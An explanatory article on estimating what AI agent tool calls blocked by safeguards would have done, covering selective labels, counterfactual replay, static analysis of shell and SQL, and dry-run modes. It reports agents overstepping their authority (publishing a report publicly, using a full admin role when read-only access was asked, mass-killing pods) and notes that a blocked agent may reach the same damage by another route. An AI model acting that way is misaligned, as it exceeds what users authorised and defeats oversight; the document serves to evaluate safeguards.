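# Computing what a blocked AI agent action would have done: how far dry runs, static analysis and replay recover the missing outcome

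## Why does blocking an agent's action hide its outcome?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it do things like edit files, run commands, query a database or send an email. The model acts by writing a request, called a tool call, that names an operation and gives its arguments, for example to delete a particular folder or pay a sum to an account. Ordinary software then carries out the request.

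Some requests are mistaken and a few are dangerous, so developers place safeguards between the request and its execution. A safeguard may be a fixed rule, a person who clicks "approve", or a classifier, here a second model that decides which proposed calls may run. For example, the guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action. If it labels the action "unsafe" or "unrelated", the action does not run.

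Blocking an action prevents its outcome, which makes it hard to tell what good the safeguard did. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier that approves or blocks calls in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In one example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched a pattern against their names and issued a command to delete the matches. Anthropic designed the classifier to block a call like this because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. If the classifier blocked the call, the record would look the same whether the deletion would have destroyed a colleague's week of unmerged work or removed a dozen unused branches that everyone wanted gone.

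### The same gap in bail decisions

Bail decisions have the same problem. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know, among other things, whether the defendant would come back to court, but we can find out only if the judge releases the defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, in which the decision being studied determines which cases have an observed outcome (a "label", in machine-learning terms).

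The released defendants do not represent the rest well, because judges release the people they expect to return. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain that a model trained on such data estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of outcome Y for a person with features X whom a judge released, while the quantity needed is P(Y | X), the chance for anyone with those features, released or not.

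Comparing detained people with released people who have similar files doesn't reliably recover the missing outcome, because a judge may act on facts that aren't in the data. For example, an employer may have come to court to vouch for one defendant without anyone recording it. If the judge released that defendant and jailed another with an identical file, the first defendant's conduct is a poor guide to what the second would have done if released.

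Most of the partial solutions to this problem rely on disagreement between judges. Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction, which starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, whose outcomes are all known. It uses a predictive model to rank these defendants by risk and counts the riskiest as detained until the release rate falls to that of a stricter judge. The researcher then compares the share of the remaining defendants who failed to appear with the share among those the stricter judge released. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) uses the nearly random assignment of cases to bail judges in New York City to correct for the missing outcomes.

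In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomised whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw an algorithm's risk assessment. They proved that such a trial identifies the difference in error rates between judges with and without the assessment, even though the error rate of each group is unknown. They found no significant improvement from showing the assessment.

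### What an agent's log leaves out

The same structure applies to agents with little change. For any tool call, let Y(1) be the outcome if the call runs and Y(0) the outcome if the safeguard blocks it. (Ben-Michael and colleagues use the reverse numbering, with 0 for release.) Every call has both outcomes in principle, but only one occurs. When the safeguard blocks a call, we observe Y(0), and Y(1) is missing.

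The number people most want from a safeguard is its precision, the share of blocked calls that would have caused harm. If Y = 1 stands for harm, precision is P(Y(1) = 1 | blocked). In an invented log of 10,000 calls, the safeguard blocked 100, and 9 of the 9,900 that ran caused harm. Y(1) is missing for all 100 blocked calls, so the log is equally consistent with a precision of 0% and a precision of 100%. The harm rate of the calls that ran (about 0.09%) would not be a sound estimate, because the safeguard blocked those 100 for looking different. The log also doesn't show what share of harmful calls the safeguard caught, which could be anything from 0 out of 9 to 100 out of 109.

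Missing outcomes make it harder to evaluate a looser safeguard than a stricter one. D'Amour (2025) describes a similar problem from his consulting work for a microlending company in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. Where an algorithm was stricter than the loan officers, he could check its decisions against repayment records for loans the officers had made. He had no such records where the algorithm was more generous, because those loans had never been made. Similarly, a stricter safeguard can be tested on last month's log, since the calls it would newly block have already run and their outcomes can be examined. A looser safeguard would allow calls that never ran, and the more of these there are, the more uncertain its effects.

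Agents are easier to study than judges in that an operator can record every input a classifier received, so hidden facts like the vouching employer need not arise, although they do when a human approves the calls. But the court methods need deciders who differ, and a deployed classifier is more like a single judge who hears every case. Some calls are also always blocked. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company designed the classifier never to approve a category of actions that includes sending code or secrets somewhere external. De-Arteaga and colleagues met the same problem in New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. If every judge detains a group, comparing judges can't show what would have happened had its members been released. They used the experts' unanimous decision as the missing label, which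 may be reasonable for experienced caseworkers. Doing the same with a safeguard assumes that every hard-blocked call was harmful, when that is what we need to find out.

Y(0), the outcome when the call is blocked, also depends on what the agent does next. In D'Amour's lending example, the outcome of a refusal is known and fixed, so he can ignore it. A blocked agent, however, keeps working. Claude Code returns the denial to the agent with an instruction to find a safer path, and hands control back to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, point out that after a block the agent may still reach the outcome its user authorised, or may lose it. A block can therefore be "precise", in that the call would have done damage, and still prevent nothing because the agent later does the same damage by another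 route.

In a laboratory, researchers can run the same task with and without the safeguard. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested its learned guardrails for coding agents this way. Reviewers credited the guardrails with a safety gain when they prevented an abnormal action that had occurred in the unguarded run, and also found that 55 of 300 guarded runs lost harmless work. A real user's session has no unguarded run to compare against.

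But Y(1) is easier to recover for a blocked tool call than for a detained defendant. The defendant's Y(1) is a choice the defendant never got to make, and no amount of paperwork can settle it. For the branch deletion, much of Y(1) was already fixed when the agent issued the call, because the pattern is in the command, the branch names are on the server, and the software deletes whatever matches.

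The environment state s is everything the call's result depends on, such as files, permissions, clocks and remote services. The tool semantics f is the rule by which the tool turns a starting state and a call a into a new state. The state after the call is f(s, a). Anyone who knows s and f can work it out without using the real server, though knowing both may not always be possible.

The call's *effect* is the change from s to f(s, a), which here is the deletion of the eleven branches. The *consequence* is what follows when people and other programs respond to that effect. For example, a colleague might miss the work, restore it from a laptop, or never notice. A consequence counts as *harm* if it is bad for someone, given what the user wanted and authorised. Computing the effect therefore fills in part of Y(1) and leaves the rest open, whereas no part of the detained defendant's missing outcome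 can be computed this way.

### What developers report instead

Developers generally don't publish the computed effects of blocked actions. Anthropic's extensive August 2026 data on auto mode are a good example of what developers publish instead. In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier replaces the approval prompts that users would otherwise see, 97% of which they approve. New sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans were to start in auto mode from 14 August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November.

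In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers refused 143 times, or 13.6%. The classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had refused. Another 110 got past both. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

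This is strong evidence about inattentive approval, at least for paid testers with no project of their own at risk. By design, it provides no data on the outcomes of blocked calls. Only the displayed text was dangerous, and approving the prompt never ran that command, so there is no Y(1) for either the human testers or the classifier. Since every planted command was dangerous by construction, the 89% is the share of dangerous commands that the classifier blocks. Precision is the share of blocked commands that are dangerous, and calculating it from the 89% also requires knowing how common dangerous calls are.

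The share of blocks that are correct depends on how common dangerous calls are. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 real calls by employees. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. At those rates, about 68% of blocks would be correct if 1 call in 100 were dangerous, about 17% if 1 in 1,000 were, and about 2% if 1 in 10,000 were. Nobody knows which of these is closest for ordinary users. The rates themselves rest on people's labels of what was dangerous, and one of them is based on only 52 cases. A count of blocks therefore doesn't measure how much good the classifier did. Anthropic comes close to treating it as if it did when it writes that denials in about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, since mid-May are "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate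 tasks", although the count alone would be the same if every denial had been a false alarm.

The session grading comes closer to measuring outcomes because it covers real work. From May to June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. The model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One scale measured the severity of harm, with 0 for a reversible change in the local workspace, 7 for something like deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was higher for manually approved sessions at every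 severity level Anthropic tested.

This is decent evidence that less goes badly wrong in flagged auto mode sessions, but weaker evidence that the blocks are the reason. Anthropic describes no random assignment of users to modes, and people who choose auto mode may do different work. Anthropic also does not describe what triggers a flag. If a blocked attempt can trigger one, the flagged auto mode sessions include some in which nothing bad ran, which would partly explain why 2.4% looks low. The grades are a model's judgment of each session, with no reported check against the systems affected. Even with random assignment and all sessions included, the comparison would give only an average difference between the modes. It would not show which blocks prevented harm, because a session ends with no harm to grade whether the block was vital or pointless.

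Anthropic describes three individual blocks from inside the company. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In the third, Claude tried to kill processes en masse across roughly two thousand pods (groups of programs that a computing cluster runs as one unit), with deletions queued behind it that, Anthropic writes, would have torn down hundreds of GPUs' worth of training jobs in progress.

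The three incidents suggest that some blocks are right, but they don't show how often, because the developer chose them. "Would have torn down" is an inference from the command, since the classifier flagged it before it ran, and the inferences about the three incidents are not equally reliable. The cloud provider's definition of the administrative role states what the role would have granted. The consequences of the public report would have depended on who found the page. The process kill is less predictable than the role grant but more predictable than the report. Its effect depended on which of the two thousand pods were still alive and whether the agent's credentials covered them, and somebody could have looked up both at the time. The loss also depended on how recently each training job had saved its progress, and might have been ten minutes of work or several days.

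## When can a tool call's effect be computed?

So far s has stood for everything a call's result depends on, clocks and remote services included. Some of that is in storage before the call starts, where an operator can copy it. The rest arrives only while the call runs, such as the time on the clock, a random number or another company's reply. If s keeps what was in storage and u covers the inputs that arrive during the call, the new state is

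s' = f(s, a, u)

where a and f are the call and the tool semantics, as before. For the branch deletion, u is close to empty, because the result depends on little beyond the branch names, the agent's permissions and the pattern in the command.

Automated planning has long described an action by the state it needs and the state it leaves. *Contract2Tool* (2026) takes this idea from STRIPS, a planning formalism that gives every action a set of preconditions and effects, and tries to infer such descriptions for agents' tools from observable evidence. The u comes from the study of cause and effect. In *Structural counterfactuals*, Pearl (2013) writes each variable as vᵢ = fᵢ(v, u), where u stands for background conditions that the model does not explain. Once u has a definite value, every other variable does too, so a question about something that never happened can have a definite answer.

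### Rerunning history without the block

Pearl answers such questions in three steps. *Abduction* infers the background conditions from the evidence. *Action* changes only the part of the model the question is about. *Prediction* calculates the outcome in the changed model under the same background conditions.

Skipping abduction gives wrong answers. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) shows this with a fire that needs both a match and oxygen. Suppose two fair coins decide whether a room has oxygen and whether somebody strikes a match. If we strike a match in rooms chosen at random, half of them burn. But the probability that a room with no fire would have burned had someone struck a match is 1/3, because the absence of fire rules out the case with both match and oxygen, and only one of the three remaining, equally likely cases has oxygen. If a single coin had decided both, a room without fire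 would certainly have no oxygen, so the probability would be 0, although striking matches in random rooms would still burn half of them.

A tool's track record therefore can't show what a particular blocked call would have done. If a cleanup script has deleted something important in half its past runs, the probability that the blocked run would have done so may still be 0 or 1, depending on what was in the folder.

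For a blocked call, abduction means recovering s and u at the moment of the block. In Pearl's procedure, the actual outcome normally provides some of the evidence about u. A blocked call leaves the environment unchanged, so nearly all the evidence must come from logs, saved copies and other records. Action means changing the safeguard's decision from "block" to "allow". The agent's reasons for proposing the call stay the same, so if it wanted to free space on a full disk, the disk is still full in the recalculated history. Prediction means computing f(s, a, u). For the branch deletion, an analyst looks up which branches the server held when the classifier intervened and which of them the agent's account could delete, treats the command as allowed, and applies the pattern.

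*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats a whole agent run as a causal model and defines five ways to intervene on a step, including forcing a particular action and resampling the agent's choice from the same language model. For a blocked call, the agent's choice is already on record, so resampling it would show what else the agent might have proposed, not what the blocked call would have done.

### Four conditions

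The calculation recovers the effect of a blocked call if four conditions hold:

1. Someone knows f or can run it.
2. Someone captured s as it stood when the call would have run.
3. u had a fixed value, or someone recorded it.
4. The modelled state contains every effect of interest.

A tool's description is an unreliable guide to f. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with clinical records, has a write operation that reports success to the agent but changes no record. Someone who inferred f from the interface would compute a change to a patient's record that the software never makes.

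Many tools provide even less information. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The standard has four optional yes-or-no hints, including whether a tool only reads data and whether it can destroy data. Even together, the hints indicate only what kind of change to expect. Developers had filled in none of them for 26% of the tools, or 47% if one publisher that supplied almost half the tools is excluded.

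Testing the tool from outside may not be enough either. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that two models can behave identically under interventions and still disagree about a counterfactual. For example, a tool might flip a coin to decide whether to clear a cache, with one version clearing it on heads and another on tails. Testers who see only how often the cache is cleared can't tell the versions apart. But if a record shows that the coin landed heads, only the first version would have cleared the cache, and only the code shows which version was installed.

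An analyst who takes s from the agent's transcript can get it wrong, because the agent's view may have been out of date. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads that a saved dataset has passed validation and proposes to promote it for wider use. If the dataset fails a new validation before the call would run, an analyst working from the transcript would wrongly report that the call would have promoted a valid dataset.

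Saved copies have gaps too. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), which replays agents' decisions from restored states, acknowledges that it checks only the restored fields its authors listed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes that researchers measure how faithfully a restored state behaves, against a threshold set in advance. It criticises *Causal Agent Replay* for reporting no such measurement and for validating its method on only two synthetic models. Asking for this measurement seems fair, since a diff from an incomplete copy looks as reliable as one from a correct copy.

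The condition on u can be hard to meet for a blocked call because some inputs would have come into being only if the call had run. A bank's reply to a blocked payment request, for example, doesn't exist because the bank never received the request. Other inputs exist whether or not the call runs, and an analyst can look them up, such as the exchange rate at the minute of the block. Randomness can fall into either group. Suppose an agent proposes to keep a random tenth of 5,000 support tickets for review and delete the rest. If the operator had fixed the random seed (the number that determines the tool's "random" choices), the analyst can list the 4,500 tickets that would have been deleted. If the tool would have drawn a fresh seed, the analyst can't list them, because the call was blocked before the draw. The tool would still have deleted 4,500 tickets, but the analyst can say only that any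 particular ticket had a 90% chance of being among them.

A diff can also be correct but incomplete. Suppose an agent proposes to close a customer's account by changing one field in a database, and a separate program cancels the customer's deliveries when that field changes. If the model covers only the database, the diff will show the changed field but not the cancelled deliveries. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) defines a state as what the available tools would report about the relevant parts of a system, and points out that one such observation may fit several different worlds. Whether the cancelled deliveries are part of the effect or a consequence of it depends on where the analyst draws the model's boundary, so the analyst should state that boundary alongside the diff.

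All four conditions can hold if researchers build the environment to meet them. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a simulated back office for an online shop that keeps its whole state in one data structure. Each tool's result depends only on that state and the call's arguments. To return to an earlier moment, the software re-executes every recorded action and checks that each response matches the original byte for byte.

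Even there, only the effect of the action itself can be computed exactly. Canale and Soulis took 143 recorded runs back to the point before the agent's first irreversible action, replayed that action, and let the same agent carry on, five times for each run. The starting state and the action were identical each time, but the language model's later choices varied. In 40 runs, at least two of the five continuations turned a failure into a success or the reverse. Canale and Soulis dropped those runs and kept only the ones whose outcome was stable.

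### Deterministic, computable and reversible

People often treat determinism, computability in practice and reversibility as one property, but a call can have any of them without the others. A tool is deterministic if s' depends only on s and a, not on u. Its effect is computable in practice if someone can obtain what the calculation needs and finish it in time for the answer to be useful. The effect is reversible if a later action can restore s.

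Whether a tool call's effect can be computed beforehand is separate from whether it can be undone. Overwriting the only copy of a file is deterministic and easy to compute, but nobody can undo it. Assigning a document to a randomly chosen reviewer can be undone with one more call, although nobody can predict whom the tool will pick. A bank's rule for rejecting suspicious payments may be deterministic, but a customer can't compute its result because the bank keeps the rule private.

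A deterministic system can be hard to predict even when nothing about it is hidden. In *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025) simulated chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Although they knew the form of the equations, slight errors in the parameters could make their counterfactual predictions badly wrong, while their estimates of what had really happened stayed accurate. The difference makes sense because observations keep correcting an estimate of the real trajectory, and there are none for the counterfactual one. Most tool calls are much less sensitive to small errors. If a copy of a database lacks one row, for example, the diff will usually be wrong by about one row. But a change to the settings of an automated trading system could be much closer to the chaotic case.

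Tool labels tend to describe whether an effect can be reversed, not whether it can be computed. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) sorts tools by whether they use only their arguments, read the state, make correctable changes or make permanent ones. A separate flag records whether a tool is idempotent, meaning that calling it twice leaves the same state as calling it once. The flag has to be separate because, as Trofimov and Novikov argue, such properties don't fit on a single scale from reversible to irreversible. Deleting a file, for example, can be idempotent and still be irreversible.

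The effect of a tool call can sometimes be computed even when the call is irreversible. Deletions, for example, are among the easiest effects to compute. This matters for safeguards because the calls that worry people most are often irreversible.

### A shell can run any program

The strongest objection is that f, the "tool semantics", may be no simpler than the world the tool acts on. A tool that adds a calendar entry has a simple f, but many coding agents have a shell, which runs any command they write, including programs they wrote a minute earlier. The f of a shell includes the behaviour of any program it could run, and a classic result in computer science shows that no general method can predict this for every program. If the program contacts other machines, f includes their behaviour too. The formula would then only restate the original problem.

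The analyst has to predict only one call with known arguments, often a simple one, rather than everything the tool can do. For example, an agent would usually delete the eleven branches through a shell, and those branches are no harder to list because the shell can also run other commands. The analyst doesn't need to understand f either, because a computer that can execute the command can compute its effect by running it on a safe copy of s.

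Where nobody can run the command, a rough model may still answer the question. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a tool by a relation that gives, for each input and starting state, all the states the system might reach during the call. The model may include states that never occur in practice, as long as it leaves out none that could. In the notation used here, it has to cover f(s, a, u) for every u that the analyst can't rule out. Suppose a command runs under an account that can write to one folder and has no network access. Its possible results are then all the possible contents of that folder. The analyst may have no idea what the program would have done there and can still be sure that it would have left the customer database alone. (Ciliberto and colleagues also require the model to allow at least one state, since any claim about the members of an empty set is trivially true.)

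This only works if the account has tight limits. If the agent has administrative control of a company's cloud systems, the possible results range from nothing happening to almost any disaster, so the analyst learns very little.

The objection is right about commands that depend on somebody else's machine. If an agent proposes to download and run a script from a website, the effect depends on what the site would have served at that moment. But who holds the code and data matters more than how many things the tool can do. Trofimov and Novikov observe that booking a flight looks like a single operation to the caller but is a workflow of unknown depth on the provider's side. The effect of a narrow booking tool can therefore be harder to compute than that of a shell command on the operator's own computer.

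### From effect to harm

The consequence c and the harm can be written in the same notation. If r stands for the responses of people, other programs and the agent itself, and w for what the user wanted and was entitled to order, then c = g(s', r) and harm = h(c, w). Neither r nor w appears in f, so even a perfect calculation of s' does not determine them.

In an invented example, the manager of an online shop asks an agent to "tidy up the customer database", and the agent proposes to delete inactive customers, which it defines as those who haven't logged in for two years. A safeguard blocks the call. An analyst then takes a copy of the database from the moment of the block and finds that 1,204 customers match. The database is set to delete a customer's orders along with the customer, and 3,911 orders are linked to these customers.

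Given the copy, the time of the call and the database's own rules, the analyst can be certain that the call would have deleted these 5,115 rows if it had run to completion, and can print every name and amount. The analyst can also look up how many of the orders are unpaid and whether last night's backup contains them. It is uncertain whether anyone would have noticed the loss while that backup still existed, whether the accountants would have needed the orders, and whether any of the customers would have asked about an old purchase.

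The manager's intent is also unknown, and it can change whether the block was useful. Suppose the shop's privacy policy is to erase customers and their orders after two years without a login, and this manager is responsible for carrying it out. The deletion is then routine, and the block only delayed it. But if the manager wanted to merge duplicate entries, the deletion would be a disaster, because many of the 1,204 customers order by phone and never log in, and the orders are the only record of what they owe. The diff is the same 5,115 rows in both cases, so computing it more precisely would not show which case applies.

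Even if the manager wants the deletion, they may have no right to order it. The order records might belong to the finance department, which would lose them even if the manager was pleased with the result. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) takes this into account in its rule for when an agent's action may take effect. The rule refers to the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy, all of which can change over time.

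Their main example shows that looking at the effect of a single call can also be too narrow. An agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and prepares a message to the on-call team. The job requires both reading the logs and telling the team. The problem appears only when someone traces the secret from the logs through the summary into the message.

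For these reasons a state change is a poor stand-in for harm, and *Lumen-bench* (2026), which replayed thousands of stored tool calls, explicitly separates the two. The diff still helps whoever has to judge the harm. A manager who would agree to delete inactive customers may not know that this would also delete those customers' orders, so "did you mean to delete 3,911 orders?" is a much better question than "did you mean to tidy up?"

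An analyst can compute much more of the outcome for some kinds of call than for others. The middle column below assumes that the four conditions hold for the system the agent acts on.

| Proposed call | What an analyst can compute | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Delete files | Which files would go, what they contain, and which ones the agent lacks permission to delete | Whether anyone needed them, and whether someone could recreate them |
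| Change a database schema, for example by dropping a column | The values lost, and the parts of the database that depend on the column | Which outside programs would fail, and how soon someone would repair them |
| Make a bank transfer | The payee, the amount, any published fee, and the payer's balance if the bank accepts | Whether the bank accepts, and whether the payee would return a mistaken payment |
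| Send an email | The exact text, attachments and addresses | Whether it gets past spam filters, who reads it, and what they do next |
| Deploy a new version of a program | Which files and settings change, and on which machines | How the new version copes with real traffic, and how users and connected services respond |

The email row has the sharpest divide. The software can reproduce the message exactly, but the text may be the least important part of the outcome. Trofimov and Novikov give the case of a supplier who acts on an offer before the sender withdraws it. A second message can cancel the offer, but it can't undo what the supplier has already done.

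## What do static analysis and dry runs show?

An analyst can often work out the middle column of that table without letting the call change anything. *Static analysis* works out the possible effects from the text of a command or program. A *dry run* is a mode in some tools that reports what the tool would change without changing anything. Both methods take little effort, but both miss some effects, often without warning.

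### Reading a shell deletion

Suppose an agent proposes deleting old build files with `rm -rf $BUILD/*`. The `rm` command deletes files, and the options `-rf` make it include whole folders and skip confirmation prompts. The shell still has to expand the argument, `$BUILD/*`, into file names.

Before `rm` starts, the shell rewrites the argument `$BUILD/*` in a process called word expansion, which *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) describes as both a strength of the shell and a danger. The shell first replaces `$BUILD` with the variable's value. If an earlier command set it to `/home/ana/shop/build`, the argument becomes `/home/ana/shop/build/*`. If nothing set it, the argument becomes `/*`, which matches nearly everything at the top of the disk. If the value contains a space, as in `/home/ana/my shop/build`, the shell splits the argument in two, and `rm` tries to delete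 `/home/ana/my` as well as the contents of a folder called `shop/build`.

Next the shell replaces the `*` with the name of every entry in the folder, except names that begin with a dot. Then `rm` deletes whatever the agent's account has permission to delete.

Someone who has only the command's text can conclude that the command deletes the visible contents of some folder, possibly of the whole disk. To narrow this down, they need the variable's value, the current folder and a directory listing, which are all part of the environment state s. They also need to know whether `build` is a real folder or a link to a shared drive, because the text is the same in both cases.

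The 2019 paper presents a shell called Smoosh that can either make real requests to the operating system or simulate them, so an analyst can watch the expansion without accessing a disk. But some expansions require running another program. In `rm $(./list-old-files)`, the shell runs the program in parentheses and uses its output as the names of the files to delete. An analyst can't list those names without running the program or knowing what it does.

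After the expansion, the analyst still needs to know what each command does. *Caruca* (2025) describes the analyser Shseer, which traces a shell script's possible effects on the file system. Shseer needs a complete specification of every command in the script, including, for example, that plain `rm` with one argument removes an ordinary file but fails if the argument is a folder or doesn't exist. Caruca derives such specifications by running commands and comparing the file system before and after, so static analysis can depend on someone having run the command earlier.

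### Reading an SQL statement

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, is usually easier to analyse than shell code. Take a statement that an agent might propose for an online shop:

`DELETE FROM coupons WHERE expires_on < CURRENT_DATE`

Parsing the blocked SQL statement gives its operation, table and condition. Coupons with no expiry date would survive, because SQL doesn't count a comparison with a missing value as true.

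The statement may also affect tables that don't appear in it. If a table of redemptions refers to the coupons, the database may delete the redemption records too, or reject the whole statement because a customer has used one of the coupons, depending on how the shop's developers declared the link. The developers may also have added a trigger, a piece of code that runs on every deletion and can write to other tables. An analyst can find all of this in the database's schema, which is also text.

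Finding the actual rows requires the live data. Replacing `DELETE` with `SELECT *` and keeping the condition lists the coupons the statement would delete. An analyst who does this a day later has to put in the date of the block. In the database system PostgreSQL, the `EXPLAIN` command estimates the number of rows without running the statement. Its variant `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` does run the statement, so using it as a preview would delete the coupons unless the user wrapped it in a transaction and rolled that back.

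### What "maybe" does to a count of harm

No analyser can correctly predict what every program will do. Suppose one could always determine whether a program would delete a certain file. Someone could then write a program that runs the analyser on its own code, deletes the file if the analyser predicts it won't, and stops without deleting it otherwise. Either prediction would be wrong, so no such analyser can exist. Practical analysers avoid this contradiction by sometimes returning "maybe".

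In practice, the more common problem is that the analyser doesn't have the relevant code. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) presents a scanner for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people add to an agent. The scanner recovers code written out as text inside a script, but not code that the script downloads or assembles while running. In the paper's evaluation, it missed one vulnerability because the dangerous content arrived during installation and became instructions in later sessions. An analyst can tell almost nothing from the command `python cleanup.py` without the file. Anthropic considers a user rule allowing every command that starts with `python` practically equivalent to allowing any shell command, and auto mode ignores such rules.

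An analyser *over-approximates* when it lists every effect it can't rule out. This is reasonable for a safeguard if missing a deletion is much worse than blocking an action unnecessarily. But it also causes some harmless actions to be labelled harmful. *Dynamic Verification for File Safety of Multithreaded Programs* (2012) called the rejection of harmless programs the main disadvantage of static analysis.

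In an invented example, an analyser checks whether each of 100 blocked shell commands would have deleted unsaved work. It finds that 15 certainly would have, 45 could not have, and 40 might have, so the true number is between 15 and 55. If only 5 of the 40 uncertain commands would have deleted unsaved work, the true number is 20, and counting all 40 as deletions gives 55, almost three times as many.

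*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the "maybe" group can be. Its safeguard checks calls against formal rules and stops any call whose effects it can't model. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, it stopped 24,461 calls during attacks in six domains, and 13% of those were to tools with unmodelled effects, such as general shell commands. Some of that 13% may well have been harmful, but the analysis can't show which.

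The range of 15 to 55 is valid only if the analyser never omits a possible effect, and simple analysers omit many. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a rule-based program to flag possibly destructive tools from the verbs, descriptions and annotations in their source code. They checked it against 40 repositories whose tools they had listed in full and found that it had missed 83% of the destructive ones, which let them correct for the error. An operator who labelled blocked calls with similar rules and didn't check them would undercount the destructive ones without knowing it.

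### What built-in previews leave out

**Terraform.** Engineers use Terraform to describe in text files the cloud machines, networks and permissions they want. It has 62% of the market for such tools, according to *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025). The command `terraform plan` previews the changes, and `terraform apply` makes them.

During a plan, Terraform consults its own record of the objects it manages, asks the cloud provider for their current settings and compares these with the text files. It then lists what it would create, change, replace or destroy. These are real requests to the real cloud, although they normally only read. (The exception is a feature called an external data source, which runs a program of the engineer's choice during the plan.)

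Some values don't exist when Terraform writes the plan, such as the identifier the provider will assign to a new machine. Terraform prints "(known after apply)" in their place. If another part of the configuration uses that identifier to look something up, Terraform delays the lookup until it applies the plan. The plan therefore contains more information about a deletion, where the provider has already assigned these values, than about a new deployment.

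Terraform marks those gaps, but it doesn't mark objects missing from its record, such as the two virtual machines in the reconciliation paper's example, which somebody added by hand. The plan also doesn't show the effects of scripts that Terraform will run on a new machine after creating it.

**Kubernetes** runs programs across a cluster of machines. Its server-side dry run sends the real request to the real server, which checks permissions, fills in default settings and validates the result, but stops before saving it. The response shows the object roughly as the server would have saved it, although generated names and timestamps may differ.

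While processing a request, the server may call admission webhooks, which are outside services that can alter or reject the request. A webhook might also have side effects, such as recording the request against a team's budget, and a dry run that called it would then make a real change. Kubernetes therefore requires whoever registers a webhook to declare that it has no side effects, or none during dry runs, but the server cannot check that the declaration is true. Older versions also accepted webhooks with side effects, and rejected any dry run that would have called one.

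More importantly, a dry run leaves out what happens after an object is saved. Kubernetes does most of its work through background programs that act on saved objects, and a dry run saves nothing for them to act on. For example, an agent might propose deleting a namespace, which is a named group that can hold an application's programs, settings and passwords. The dry run would report the deletion of one namespace, but the real call would go on to delete everything in it.

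Ansible sets up machines by working through a list of tasks. Its check mode, a dry run, can wrongly predict the result of a task that depends on an earlier one. If we ignore outside inputs, a real run of tasks a₁ and a₂ from state s ends in the state f(f(s, a₁), a₂). Check mode doesn't carry out a₁, so it has to assess a₂ from s. If a₁ installs a web server and a₂ edits the server's configuration file, check mode may report that a₂ fails because the file doesn't exist, even though a₂ would succeed in a real run.

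In check mode, many Ansible modules, the components that carry out tasks, predict the changes they would make and can show changes to a file line by line. A module that doesn't support check mode does nothing and reports no change. Tasks that run shell commands usually use such modules, so a later task that depends on a command's output won't have it. An author can also set a task to run normally in check mode, often because later tasks need its result.

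**Cloud "DryRun" flags.** Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, EC2, accepts a `DryRun` flag on many requests. With the flag set, EC2 checks whether the caller has permission and returns one error code if they do and another if they don't. It doesn't report which disks would be deleted along with a machine. Dry-run options with similar names can report different things. For example, Amazon's command-line tool has a `--dryrun` option for deleting stored files that lists each file it would delete.

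A permission check is still useful for judging a block. If the agent's account lacked permission to terminate the machine, the attempt would have failed even without the safeguard.

Some services without a dry run offer a substitute. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a read-only quote, which shows a price before anyone commits to it. A hold that expires is a weaker substitute because it has a real but temporary effect, and a negotiation offers neither a quote nor a hold.

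### How often does a change pass its preview and then fail?

The best evidence concerns infrastructure tools, but most of it tests something weaker than a full preview.

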